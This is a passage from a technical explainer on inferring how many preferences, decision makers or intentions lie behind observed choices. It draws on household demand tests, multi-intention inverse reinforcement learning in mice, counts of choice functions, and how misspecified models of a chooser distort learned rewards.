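The amount of data per person also matters. In a second dataset, 686 people chose between lotteries, and the gap between the two measures was 0.38 with one choice per person and 0.94 with ten. More choices give people more chances to contradict each other. The five types of Danish milk buyer were found using one month of purchases per household, so a longer record might well have required more types.

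Seror also found that different sorting methods disagreed considerably about which households belonged together, though the overall pattern of differences was stable. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to count types. *How different are we?* (Surana, 2025) instead estimates the distance between two people, based on how many pairs of baskets they would rank in opposite orders. Choices reveal only part of each ranking, so the method gives a lower and an upper bound on this distance. Surana then groups similar people and tests the groups by predicting purchases that the method hasn't used. These groups predicted better than groups based on observed characteristics, which supports using them for forecasting, though a different number of groups might forecast almost as well.

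### Counting the decision makers in a household

Families offer a better test because we know how many people live in them. An economist usually sees only a household's total purchases, not who wanted what. Even so, the way those purchases respond to prices can reveal a minimum number of people who influence what the household buys.

The evidence is in the Slutsky matrix, a table with a row and a column for each good. The entry in the tea row and the coffee column shows how much the household's tea purchases change when coffee becomes slightly more expensive and the household receives just enough extra money to still afford its old basket. For a person who maximizes one utility function, the table is symmetric, so the effect of coffee's price on tea purchases equals the effect of tea's price on coffee purchases.

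A couple can break this symmetry without either partner being inconsistent. In *Characterizing Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) assume only that a group's decisions are efficient, meaning that no other affordable plan would make one member better off without making another worse off. Such a group acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that reflect their bargaining power and may depend on prices. For instance, a higher petrol price might weaken the bargaining position of the partner who drives to work. The household's purchases would then shift towards the other partner's tastes, in addition to the usual response to prices.

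For S members, they write the Slutsky matrix L as

L = Σ + R, where Σ is symmetric and R has rank at most S − 1

The symmetric part is what we would see if bargaining power stayed fixed, and R is the effect of shifts in power. In a couple, only one weight can vary freely, because the two must sum to one. If a_i is the change in purchases of good i when the first partner's weight rises, and b_j is the effect of the price of good j on that weight, each entry of R is a_i·b_j. Every column is then a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the rank of R (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most one. A third member adds a second free weight, and so a second such product to each entry.

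An economist can't observe Σ and R separately but can remove Σ by subtracting from L its mirror image, in which rows and columns change places. The result, M, has rank at most 2(S − 1). For a single person, every entry of M is zero. For a couple, each entry m_ij equals a_i·b_j − a_j·b_i, and some algebra shows that for any four goods

m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0

If m₁₂ and m₃₄ were both 1 and the other four entries were zero, the left side would be 1, so it would take at least three efficient decision makers to produce the purchases.

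The test needs at least three goods to refute the hypothesis of one decision maker, five for two and seven for three. Nothing is testable when there are as many members as goods, because Chiappori and Ekeland prove that we can then invent members and bargaining weights to produce any smooth pattern of demand that uses up the budget, at least for prices near the ones observed. The result resembles Ambrus and Rozen's theorem, but here we know exactly how many members are too many for a test.

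They also prove that when a pattern passes the test for S members, some group of S members could have produced it. We therefore can't use a pass to infer anything about what the members want, or even whether they consume the goods together or separately.

Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori, who derived the condition for couples, tested it in 1998 on Canadian data on household spending. Single people's purchases were consistent with a symmetric matrix. Couples' purchases were not, but they satisfied the weaker condition for two decision makers. These results fit the theory, but Browning and Chiappori took the number of people in each household from the survey rather than inferring it from the purchases.

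Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2005), in *Household consumption choices in the presence of several decision makers*, extended the test to 2,745 British families of a couple and one child over 16, all three with an income. They divided spending into 11 categories and estimated M from prices between 1982 and 1993. They rejected every rank below four, but not four itself (p = 0.21). A rank of four requires at least three decision makers, and each home had only three people, so the child apparently took part in the decisions.

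In a later version of the study, *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?*, Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2010) divided the families by the child's age and sex. They found evidence of three decision makers in families with a daughter and in families with a child aged 16 to 21. In families with a son or with a child aged 22 or older, they could establish only two. Sons may still have influence, because the test gives only a minimum number of decision makers. It misses a member whose tastes match someone else's or whose bargaining power doesn't change with prices.

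The test can also count too many decision makers. The survey recorded each family's spending for only two weeks, so the researchers had to combine thousands of families to see how purchases respond to prices. If families differ in ways the model leaves out, the combined matrix can be asymmetric even if each family has a single decision maker. Differences between families could look like disagreement within them, just as pooling votes produced a cycle among the three answers. The researchers allowed for some differences, such as region and home ownership, but their estimates also depend on the form they assumed for the demand function.

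### Counting the intentions of mice

The same question comes up in machine learning when an animal or a person changes goals partway through a task. Researchers call these goals intentions and try to infer a separate reward function for each, along with when the switches happen. An ordinary IRL method would blend them into a single reward function.

One approach uses a Dirichlet-process prior to let the program add intentions as it goes. The prior works roughly as follows. Once the program has sorted n stretches of behaviour, the next stretch starts a new intention with prior probability α/(n + α). Otherwise it joins an existing intention, more likely one that already has many stretches. With α set to 1, the hundredth stretch has a 1% chance of starting a new intention before the program considers how well the existing ones fit. The number of intentions has no upper limit, but the low prior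 probability discourages new ones, so α plays much the same part as Liang's penalty.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) reports that such models often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly among them. Later versions discourage the switching but need a lot of computation. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of intentions, and reports that this works better than assuming too few or too many.

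The other approach is to fit models with one intention, two, three and so on, and compare them. Zhu and colleagues did this for mice that could roam a dark maze with 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours. Thirsty mice could get water at one spot. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each additional parameter, and the model with two intentions scored best. Under one intention, which they named "thirsty", the mice headed straight for the water. Under the other, named "tired", the mice went back to the entrance and stayed there.

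In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) reanalysed the data on the thirsty mice and settled on three intentions: finding water, going home and exploring. Their method uses a small neural network that keeps track of what the animal has done so far, so it can represent a mouse that loses interest in water after drinking. They also applied it to recordings of people steering a robot arm. They compared models by how well each predicted behaviour it hadn't been fitted to. The table converts their scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the action taken.

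| Number of intentions | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

Scores on held-out behaviour keep rising up to six motivations, the largest number tried. Testing on held-out behaviour is meant to limit the number, since a model that has merely memorized its data should do worse on new data. Sheng and colleagues chose three motivations for the mice because the gains become smaller after that, the maze offers two obvious goals, and an earlier study had used three. For the robot arm they chose four, which they could recognize as approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to interpret.

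There may be a technical reason why the scores don't level off. At each step, a network uses both the position and the action to determine which intention is active. If the score for an action uses the network's output from that same step, the model is predicting the action partly from the action itself. A mouse in the maze has four possible moves, so four intentions that each favour a different move could account for any path, just as three rankings could account for any of the diner's orders. The robot data have 32 possible actions, which leaves room for many more intentions. For the mice, the researchers penalized rapid switching, which would limit the effect.

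Interpretation influenced the number of intentions in the earlier study too. Zhu and colleagues analysed nine mice that were learning which of two spouts gave water. Two and three intentions did about equally well on the criterion, and the researchers chose three because it made better biological sense. They argue that researchers should be free to choose the number based on how fine a distinction they want to make. That is reasonable if intentions are a way of summarizing behaviour, but harder to accept if the number is supposed to be a fact about the mouse.

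### Why the same choices can't supply the number and test it

Suppose an analyst applies Liang's method to a thousand restaurant orders and finds two preferences. Those orders can't also test the result, as with Kalai and colleagues' smallest number. The theorem gives conditions under which the estimate will be right, but these are assumptions about mistakes and menus that the analyst has not tested.

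The analyst could test the result on new orders by predicting that two rankings will again leave about 7% unexplained, and would have to give up the claim if they left 30%. A stricter test would reuse the two rankings found in the first thousand orders instead of finding the best two for the new ones. Either way, the new menus must make it possible to detect a third preference. The claim can't fail if every menu lists only two dishes, because a ranking and its reverse will explain every order.

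Held-out data no longer provide an independent test once a researcher has used them to choose the number of motivations. If the researcher tries six models on the same held-out mice and keeps the one with the best score, testing that model requires another group of mice that wasn't used to choose it.

Evidence from outside the choices can help show what an inferred intention represents. Zhu and colleagues also studied mice that had not been deprived of water. The best model again had two intentions, but these were exploring and going home, and neither led to the water. Because the experimenters controlled the animals' thirst, this is good evidence that the "thirsty" intention in the first group had something to do with thirst. The comparison doesn't show that two is the right number of intentions for either group.

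In the British families, the purchases implied at least three decision makers, and the headcount allowed at most three. These two limits came from different sources and could have conflicted. Even this argument assumes that each person has one set of preferences, but a parent torn between thrift and indulgence might count as two decision makers.

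## How much behaviour does a hypothesis with several motivations rule out?

A hypothesis can be falsifiable and still exclude very little. The claim that a diner has at most two rankings could turn out to be false, but if almost any set of orders would fit it, we learn hardly anything when his do. With only a few options, we can count exactly how many sets of choices a hypothesis excludes.

### Counting the choice functions

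With three dishes, a hypothesis that allows a second ranking no longer rules out any behaviour, because two rankings can explain all 24 choice functions.

A fourth dish raises the number of choice functions to 20,736, because there are six menus of two dishes, four of three and one of four (2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4). Only 24 of these functions can be explained by a single ranking, but 17,664 (85%) can be explained by two rankings, and all of them by three.

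Suppose the diner orders steak from a menu of steak, chicken, pasta and fish. One ranking must then have steak on top, so the other must explain every order of something else when steak is available. Suppose he also orders chicken from steak, chicken and pasta, then pasta from steak, pasta and fish, then fish from steak, fish and chicken. The other ranking would have to put chicken above pasta, pasta above fish and fish above chicken, which is impossible. Half of the 3,072 choice functions that two rankings exclude contain a circle like this. In the other half, the menus with steak determine the second ranking, but the two rankings can't explain all his orders from menus without steak.

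Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, counted the choice functions on four options that various other models explain. Two of these models assume that a person has one ranking but doesn't notice every option. Under "limited attention", removing an option the person had overlooked doesn't change what else they notice. Under "overwhelming choice", large menus distract people, so a person who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on a smaller menu that still includes it. The table compares their counts with those for rankings in no fixed order.

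| Hypothesis | Choice functions explained | Share of 20,736 |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 24 | 0.1% |
| Two ordered rationales | 264 | 1.3% |
| Any number of ordered rationales | 360 | 1.7% |
| Overwhelming choice | 7,296 | 35% |
| Limited attention | 7,776 | 38% |
| Two rankings in no fixed order | 17,664 | 85% |
| Three rankings in no fixed order | 20,736 | 100% |

Rationales applied in a fixed order explain less than 2% of the choice functions, however many are allowed, while two rankings in no fixed order explain 85%. The number of motivations is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour a hypothesis rules out unless we also know how the motivations combine.

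The share also determines how much we learn from a good fit. Suppose we think it equally likely that someone uses ordered rationales or picks at random, and then find that ordered rationales explain all their choices from four options. A random chooser would pass this test only 1.7% of the time, so the odds are about 58 to 1 in favour of ordered rationales. If we had tested for two rankings in no fixed order, a random chooser would have passed 85% of the time, and the odds would be only 1.2 to 1. Random choice is easy to rule out, though, and passing either test doesn't rule out a single ranking, because someone with a single ranking would always pass both.

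### Why most models exclude nearly everything when there are many options

With three options, 25% of choice functions follow a single ranking, but with four only 0.12% do. With five options there are about 310 billion choice functions and only 120 rankings, so the share is about four in ten billion. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that the share of choice functions explained also falls towards zero as options are added for 13 published models, including every model in the table except rankings in no fixed order.

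The proof relies on the fact that if one of these models explains someone's choices from a large set of options, it also explains their choices from any part of that set. For example, twenty dishes can be divided into five groups of four. No menu belongs to two groups, so a random chooser's orders within one group are independent of those within another. Ordered rationales explain 1.7% of the choice functions in each group, so they can explain at most 0.017⁵ of the choice functions on all twenty dishes, or less than two in a billion.

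Giarlotta and colleagues get much smaller figures by letting two groups share one dish, since such groups still have no menu of two or more dishes in common. Sixteen dishes arranged in a square contain twenty groups of this kind, including the four rows and the four columns. With these twenty groups, the bound for ordered rationales is about one in 10³⁵. Even limited attention, which explains 38% of the choice functions on four options, explains fewer than one in a hundred million on sixteen.

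The argument also applies when the number of rankings is capped but their order can vary. Two such rankings explain 85% of the choice functions on four dishes, so they explain at most 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of those on sixteen dishes.

It doesn't cover an unlimited number of these rankings, because the model must fail to explain at least one choice function. With no limit on the number of rankings, the model explains 100% of the choice functions in every group, and 100% to any power is still 100%. A limit that rises with the number of options can also rule out nothing, since N − 1 rankings are enough to explain every choice function on N options.

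Theorists can avoid this by tying each ranking to something on the menu. In *Context-sensitive rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia let the most noticeable option determine which ranking applies, so frog's legs might always trigger the same ranking. Their model is a special case of limited attention, so it excludes at least 62% of the choice functions on four options without limiting the number of rankings in advance.

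### Near misses and small samples

Counting treats a near miss as a complete failure, and it doesn't work when people name amounts of money or probabilities instead of picking from a list. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a measure of restrictiveness that avoids both problems. They generate random datasets, fit the model to each as closely as possible, and divide the remaining error by the error of a simple baseline model. The average of this ratio is 0 for a model that can fit anything and 1 for a model that never improves on the baseline. They found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible, so counting parameters can mislead in the same way as counting motivations.

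Basu and Echenique's measure uses sample size to indicate how much evidence a sceptic should ask for. Suppose someone compares ten options, two at a time. If we choose nine pairs that don't form a loop, some ranking will fit whatever the person answers. Any ten pairs contain a loop, so the answers could run in a circle and refute the hypothesis of a single ranking. Two rankings, applied in no fixed order, can explain any answers to all 45 pairs, since one can be the reverse of the other. A perfect fit to all 45 answers would therefore support the hypothesis of a single ranking, but it wouldn't test the hypothesis of two.

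### When some menus are missing

The counts for four options assume that the observer sees a choice from every menu, which Giarlotta and colleagues acknowledge hardly ever happens. When some menus are missing, a hypothesis may exclude nothing. Suppose we see what the diner orders from all four dishes and from every pair, but never from three. If he orders steak from the full menu, a ranking with steak on top and the reverse of that ranking can together explain that choice and any choices he makes from the pairs. So the hypothesis of two rankings, which excluded 15% of the complete records, excludes none of these incomplete ones.

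De Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited datasets*, study what theories of this kind imply when data are incomplete. They warn that checking the condition that characterizes a theory, such as IIA, only on the observed menus can lead researchers to accept a theory that could not have produced the data.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. No ranking fits these choices, but a record of the pairs alone doesn't violate IIA, so checking only the recorded choices would miss the inconsistency. To test the theory correctly, we check whether any choice from all three drinks would make the complete record satisfy it. Here none would, because each drink loses to another in a pair, so choosing it from all three would violate IIA.

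### Dresses and ponchos

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* tests several models on two experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of an online knitting community. In one, 277 people chose from all 11 possible menus of two or more dresses from a set of four. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus drawn from a set of five ponchos: the full set, every set of four and every pair, but no sets of three. Participants received a knitting pattern as a reward.

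For 195 people in the dress experiment (70%) and 169 in the poncho experiment (50%), each person's choices all fit a single ranking. This is strong evidence that most of these people had a single ranking, because random choices would fit one about once in 860 attempts with the dresses and once in 44,000 with the ponchos.

The table shows how well three other models explained the remaining 82 and 167 people, and how often the same models explained simulated people who chose at random.

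| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random choosers | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordered rationales | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

Limited attention explained the choices of everyone in the poncho experiment, but it also explained those of all 10,000 simulated random choosers. This happened because there were no data on choices from menus of three, so the theorist can assume whatever is convenient about them. If a person notices all three ponchos on a menu, the model doesn't restrict what they notice once one is removed, so the choices from larger menus barely restrict the choices from pairs. Overwhelming choice doesn't have this weakness, because someone who notices a poncho on a menu of four must also notice it in every pair that includes it.

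The economist Reinhard Selten suggested subtracting the share of random data a model fits from the share of real data it fits. By this measure, limited attention scores highest for the dresses, with 55 percentage points, and overwhelming choice for the ponchos, with 41. Dividing the real share by the random share instead puts ordered rationales first in both experiments, with ratios of about 4 and 32, though they explain only four of the 82 people and 16 of the 167. A model can have a high ratio because it excludes nearly all random behaviour, even if it also excludes most of what people do.

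For many of these people, a single ranking with a mistake or two may be a better explanation than any of the three models. Changing one of their 11 choices would make 56 of the 82 fit a single ranking, and changing one or two of 16 choices would do the same for 133 of the 167. Fewer than 2.5% of random choosers come this close. If we include these people, a single ranking accounts for about nine in ten participants in each experiment.

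The near fit also shows more clearly what people want, since it usually leaves only one possible ranking. In the dress experiment, the limited-attention hypothesis left an average of 1,932 possible combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention for each person it explained.

A theorist could still explain each of the 56 perfectly by adding a second motivation, a ranking with the odd choice on top. Three rankings would explain all 277 people in the dress experiment, but they would also explain 277 people who chose at random.

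### Predicting flights, hotels and news

A flexible model also gains support if it correctly predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a version of Ambrus and Rozen's multi-self theory this way, using records of which flight, hotel or news story people clicked on from a list of up to 10 or 12. Their model combined 24 score functions, which serve as the motivations. The menu could affect how much weight each function received, how it scored the options, or both.

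The table shows how often each model's top prediction was right on new choices. The standard model has one score function and satisfies IIA, while the mixed model assumes several types of user.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.2% | 14.1% | 22.2% |
| Standard model | 38.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| Several types of user | 38.0% | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| 24 motivations, menu affects weights | 40.0% | 31.3% | 37.9% |
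| 24 motivations, menu affects judgements | 39.6% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| 24 motivations, menu affects both | 45.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |

For flights, the full model beat the standard model by 7 points and the next-best model, a general-purpose neural network, by 5. For hotels and news, it beat the next-best model by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, about one standard error, and in both cases the next-best model satisfied IIA. So allowing the menu to affect choices clearly helped in one of the three settings.

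Adding more motivations soon stopped helping much. About 90% of the gain came with the first four, although the theory behind the model may require five for every violation of IIA. The rule for combining motivations made a larger difference. With the same 24 motivations, accuracy on flights ranged from 39.6% to 45.4% depending on the rule. The score functions may not correspond to anything travellers care about, and the models were small and learned from about 5,000 choices at a time. But the results show that a hypothesis that could in principle fit any data can make useful predictions when it is kept small and tested on new choices.

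### Different tastes or difficult comparisons

In many datasets each person makes only a few choices, so researchers pool choices across people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, asks what to conclude when the pooled choices don't fit a standard model. Noisy rationality is one of a family of models in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their positions on a single scale of value. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one scale, KitKat would be further from Fruit Snacks than from M&M's, so people should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 84% of the time.

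The figures may arise because people find it harder to compare chocolate with fruit than to compare two chocolates, and so choose less consistently. They could also come from people who never hesitate but have different tastes. In Si's example, 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks, and 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. The other 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, with 23% preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16% preferring M&M's to KitKat.

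Each explanation fits some data that the other can't. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. A shared ranking can explain this if A and C are hard to compare. Differences in taste can't, because if each person has a fixed ranking, at least 80% must rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Si shows that adding the usual kind of noise doesn't change this. But differences in taste can explain a circle of two-thirds majorities, like the earlier one among three answers, which a shared ranking can't explain however hard the comparisons are.

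Si tested both explanations on the snack experiment and on one in which people judged how similar images were. In both experiments, the explanation based on differences in taste accounted for more of the real data and ruled out more of the random data than the one based on difficult comparisons.

Si allows any number of types, but the hypothesis still rules out a lot of behaviour because each type makes up the same share of the population whichever pair people are comparing. Kalai and colleagues impose no such constraint, since a person can switch to a different ranking for every menu.

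### What population data can hide

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that a mixture of rankings can fit the pooled data even when not every person has a ranking. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers rank chicken first, steak second and frog's legs last, and the other half rank steak first, chicken second and frog's legs last. Chicken and steak then each get half the orders, whether the menu has only those two dishes or also includes frog's legs.

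Suppose instead that half the customers behave like Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs appear, and the other half switch from steak to chicken. None of the customers follows a single ranking, but their violations of IIA cancel out, so the restaurant would still sell exactly the same dishes from every menu.

The cancellation has to be exact in this example. If 51% order chicken from both menus, at least 2% of customers must have ordered it both times, and those customers' choices fit a ranking. Exact cancellation matters less when tastes are more varied. Caliari and Petri prove that if no more than a quarter of the population shares any one ranking, the same totals could always come from people who all violate IIA.

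Pooled data can also mislead in the other direction, by ruling out a hypothesis that fits almost everyone. Suppose nobody ever orders frog's legs, 98% of customers order chicken when the only alternative is steak, and 99% of the same customers order it when frog's legs are also available. If every customer had a fixed ranking of the dishes, adding a dish could never raise chicken's share, so the hypothesis that they all have one is false. Yet at least 97% of them ordered chicken both times, which fits a single ranking.

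The snack data leave the same doubt. The same three percentages would result if 39% of people chose in a circle, taking KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over Fruit Snacks and Fruit Snacks over KitKat, and the rest had consistent rankings: 42% with KitKat first and M&M's last, 16% with M&M's first and Fruit Snacks last, and 3% with KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last. To find out whether anyone chooses in a circle, a researcher would have to record each person's choices from all three pairs, as Manzini did with the dresses.

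## What goes wrong when the model of the chooser is wrong?

Suppose a navigation app infers how a driver weighs time against scenery and then starts choosing her routes. Her past trips may fit several reward functions, or the app may have assumed the wrong planner, for example by treating a habit as a preference. These problems matter to her only if they lead to worse routes. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound applied to a helper with no information about the planner. An app usually has a roughly correct model of the planner, so we need to know how much worse the remaining error can make the routes.

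### When ambiguity and error do no harm

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) counts ambiguity as harmless if all the compatible reward functions rank every policy in the same order, since a system can then use any of them and reach the same decision. The ambiguity under noisy rationality is harmless in this sense, because potential shaping cancels out when two policies are compared.

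Assuming a faultless planner is not enough to identify the reward function. Suppose the commuter cycles on dry mornings and takes the bus on wet ones, and the two are equally common. Cycling may be better by 10 units when it is dry and the bus better by 2 when it is wet, or cycling may be better by 2 when it is dry and the bus better by 10 when it is wet. Both reward functions make the observed policy optimal, but always cycling beats always taking the bus only under the first. A helper who can pay for either a bicycle or a season ticket, but not both, needs to know which reward function is correct.

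To measure errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when they rank all policies alike. An assumed planner f tolerates a true planner g if the inferred reward function is always within a chosen distance ε of the true one. The observed behaviour must also be possible under f. For noisy rationality, they prove that this happens exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)), where t never moves a reward function by more than ε

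A bias is tolerable when the person still behaves exactly as the assumed kind of chooser would with slightly different rewards.

If the observer guesses β wrong, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale. For example, if Ann's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, all the inferred reward differences are twice as large as they should be. This does not change which policy is best for her, but it does distort comparisons between her rewards and Bob's.

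Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the worse course of action look better. In the evenings example, the true discount factor was 0.5, and going out every evening beat staying in every evening by 2.30 units under every compatible reward function. Suppose the observer assumes 0.6 instead. One reward function that then fits the choices perfectly has v at −20 for rested and 0 for tired. If someone later corrects the discount factor to 0.5 but keeps this reward function, staying in every evening comes out better by 1.70 units. If the observer had assumed 0.51, the same reversal would have required v for rested to be below about −115 with tired still at 0, but the choices don't rule that out.

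Errors about the environment have a similar effect when rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose the observer thinks an action succeeds nine times in ten. Rewards of 100 for success and −900 for failure then average zero, the same as rewards of zero for both outcomes. If the action actually succeeds eight times in ten, the first pair of rewards averages −100.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed choice rates can reverse the inferred values. Someone who picks A over B 51% of the time and someone who picks A 49% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Since noisy rationality always allows for people this close to indifferent, no guarantee against such reversals can cover everyone.

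These results concern the worst case, and the examples suggest when it is likely. The 51% chooser loses very little from bad advice, but the distance doesn't depend on the size of rewards and counts the reversal as total. The discounting example needed extreme rewards and a change in the discount factor halfway through. An adviser who used 0.6 throughout would find going out better by 2.76 units, not far from the truth. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

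Observers can also be wrong about which options were available. If a restaurant has run out of fish, for example, a diner's order of chicken isn't evidence of whether they prefer chicken to fish. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

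### People who reverse their plans

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Many psychologists think people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 unit, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k set to 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

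−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person wants to join. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and they would rather go home. Their rewards haven't changed. The workout has come closer, and its cost has grown faster in their eyes than its benefits. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle the reversal. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees skipping the exercise and never buys the membership.

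An observer who assumed that people discount exponentially and plan without error would misread two of these people. To explain why the naive person pays and leaves, the observer would have to conclude that buying memberships is not a cost to that person, and might recommend buying another. The sophisticated person would seem to think that exercise isn't worth the trouble, when they might want a way to commit to it in advance.

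Even when an observer knows exactly how a person discounts, the person's behaviour can leave their rewards too ambiguous to work out what they would do under a different discount function. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment where episodes end after a limited time, if the two functions weigh the next step differently. For example, an adviser could not learn what a more patient version of the gym-goer would choose, even from unlimited observations of the impatient one. They leave open how large the errors are when the observer assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

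The gym-goer has one reward function but ranks the same two plans differently at different times, so an analyst who counted rankings would infer two motivations. An adviser can't learn from the choices which ranking to serve.

### Learning the bias from data

A program might learn a bias instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved through 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The researchers used a neural network in place of the planner and trained it to reproduce the simulated people's behaviour.

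Shah and colleagues knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this couldn't work without further assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and then tried two additional assumptions. The first was that the observer already knows the rewards for some tasks, so the program could learn the planner from those tasks first. The second was that people are close to optimal. In that version, the network first learned to imitate a faultless planner, and the program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

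The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward an agent would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. Averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator, the method with known rewards reached 90% and the near-optimal one 86%. Networks that assumed noisy rationality reached 80%, and those that assumed faultless planning reached 67%. When the program learned the planner and rewards together without starting near the optimum, it reached only 3%, as we would expect if nothing distinguishes a planner from its reverse.

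However, the networks were poor planners. For a faultless demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm reached 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Although the exact algorithm assumed no bias, it also beat the learned planners on all five kinds of biased demonstrator that chose without noise. This may be because a biased demonstrator in these grids still tends to end up on the best square, which is most of what an observer needs to know. But with a noisily rational demonstrator, the exact algorithm fell to 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, with the networks of the time, imprecise planning lost more than learning the bias gained.

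### When irrational people reveal more

A bias can help an observer infer what someone values, if the observer knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random environments, seven of the eight revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did, at the right strength and with enough data. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

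Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars no matter how much she values speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake by leaving the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. Out of four possible reward functions, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25% after watching the far-sighted driver, which is no better than guessing, and 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver.

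The advantage disappears if the observer ignores the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, the observer's conclusions were sometimes worse than its guesses before seeing any behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes the person considered both rewards will conclude that the distant one can't be much larger.

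In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that arbitrarily small errors can be disastrous, because Chan and colleagues' random environments excluded extreme rewards like those in the evenings example. The observer chose among only 64 reward functions, all of moderate size. The findings are averages over such cases, and all the people were simulated. With real people, the researchers would have had no independent record of the true rewards to check against.

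In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, rather than a model of the bias. If a driver who always takes the coast road loses at most 10 units, we can discard every reward function under which another route would be better by more than 10. Each additional demonstrator can exclude more candidates. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the truly best policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward function, even if no demonstrator comes close to following it. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which standard methods based on noisy choice or on rankings of demonstrators keep a fixed error that their method avoids.

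The limits have to be chosen somehow, though, and a limit that is too low will exclude the true reward. A constant reward also passes every test, as in Amin and Singh's experiments.

### What people mean when they compare

Preference learning needs a model of the chooser too. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, most methods assume they prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which in an environment without chance is

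regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the most that anyone could still earn from a given state.

In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −5. The rewards sum to 0 in the first clip and −5 in the second, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first. But the first driver has a regret of 100, having turned a safe position into one worth −100, while the second has a regret of 0, having done as well as anyone could. Most people would surely prefer the second clip. A program that assumed they were comparing sums would infer that scraping a wall is better than driving fast without touching anything.

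Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify which policies are optimal, because the clips with zero regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal. Comparisons based on summed reward may not identify the optimal policies. Suppose someone in a maze loses 1 unit of reward with every step until they reach the exit. If they gained 1 unit per step instead, comparisons between clips of equal length would stay the same, because both sums would rise by the same amount. These comparisons therefore can't show whether the person should hurry to the exit or stay in the maze forever.

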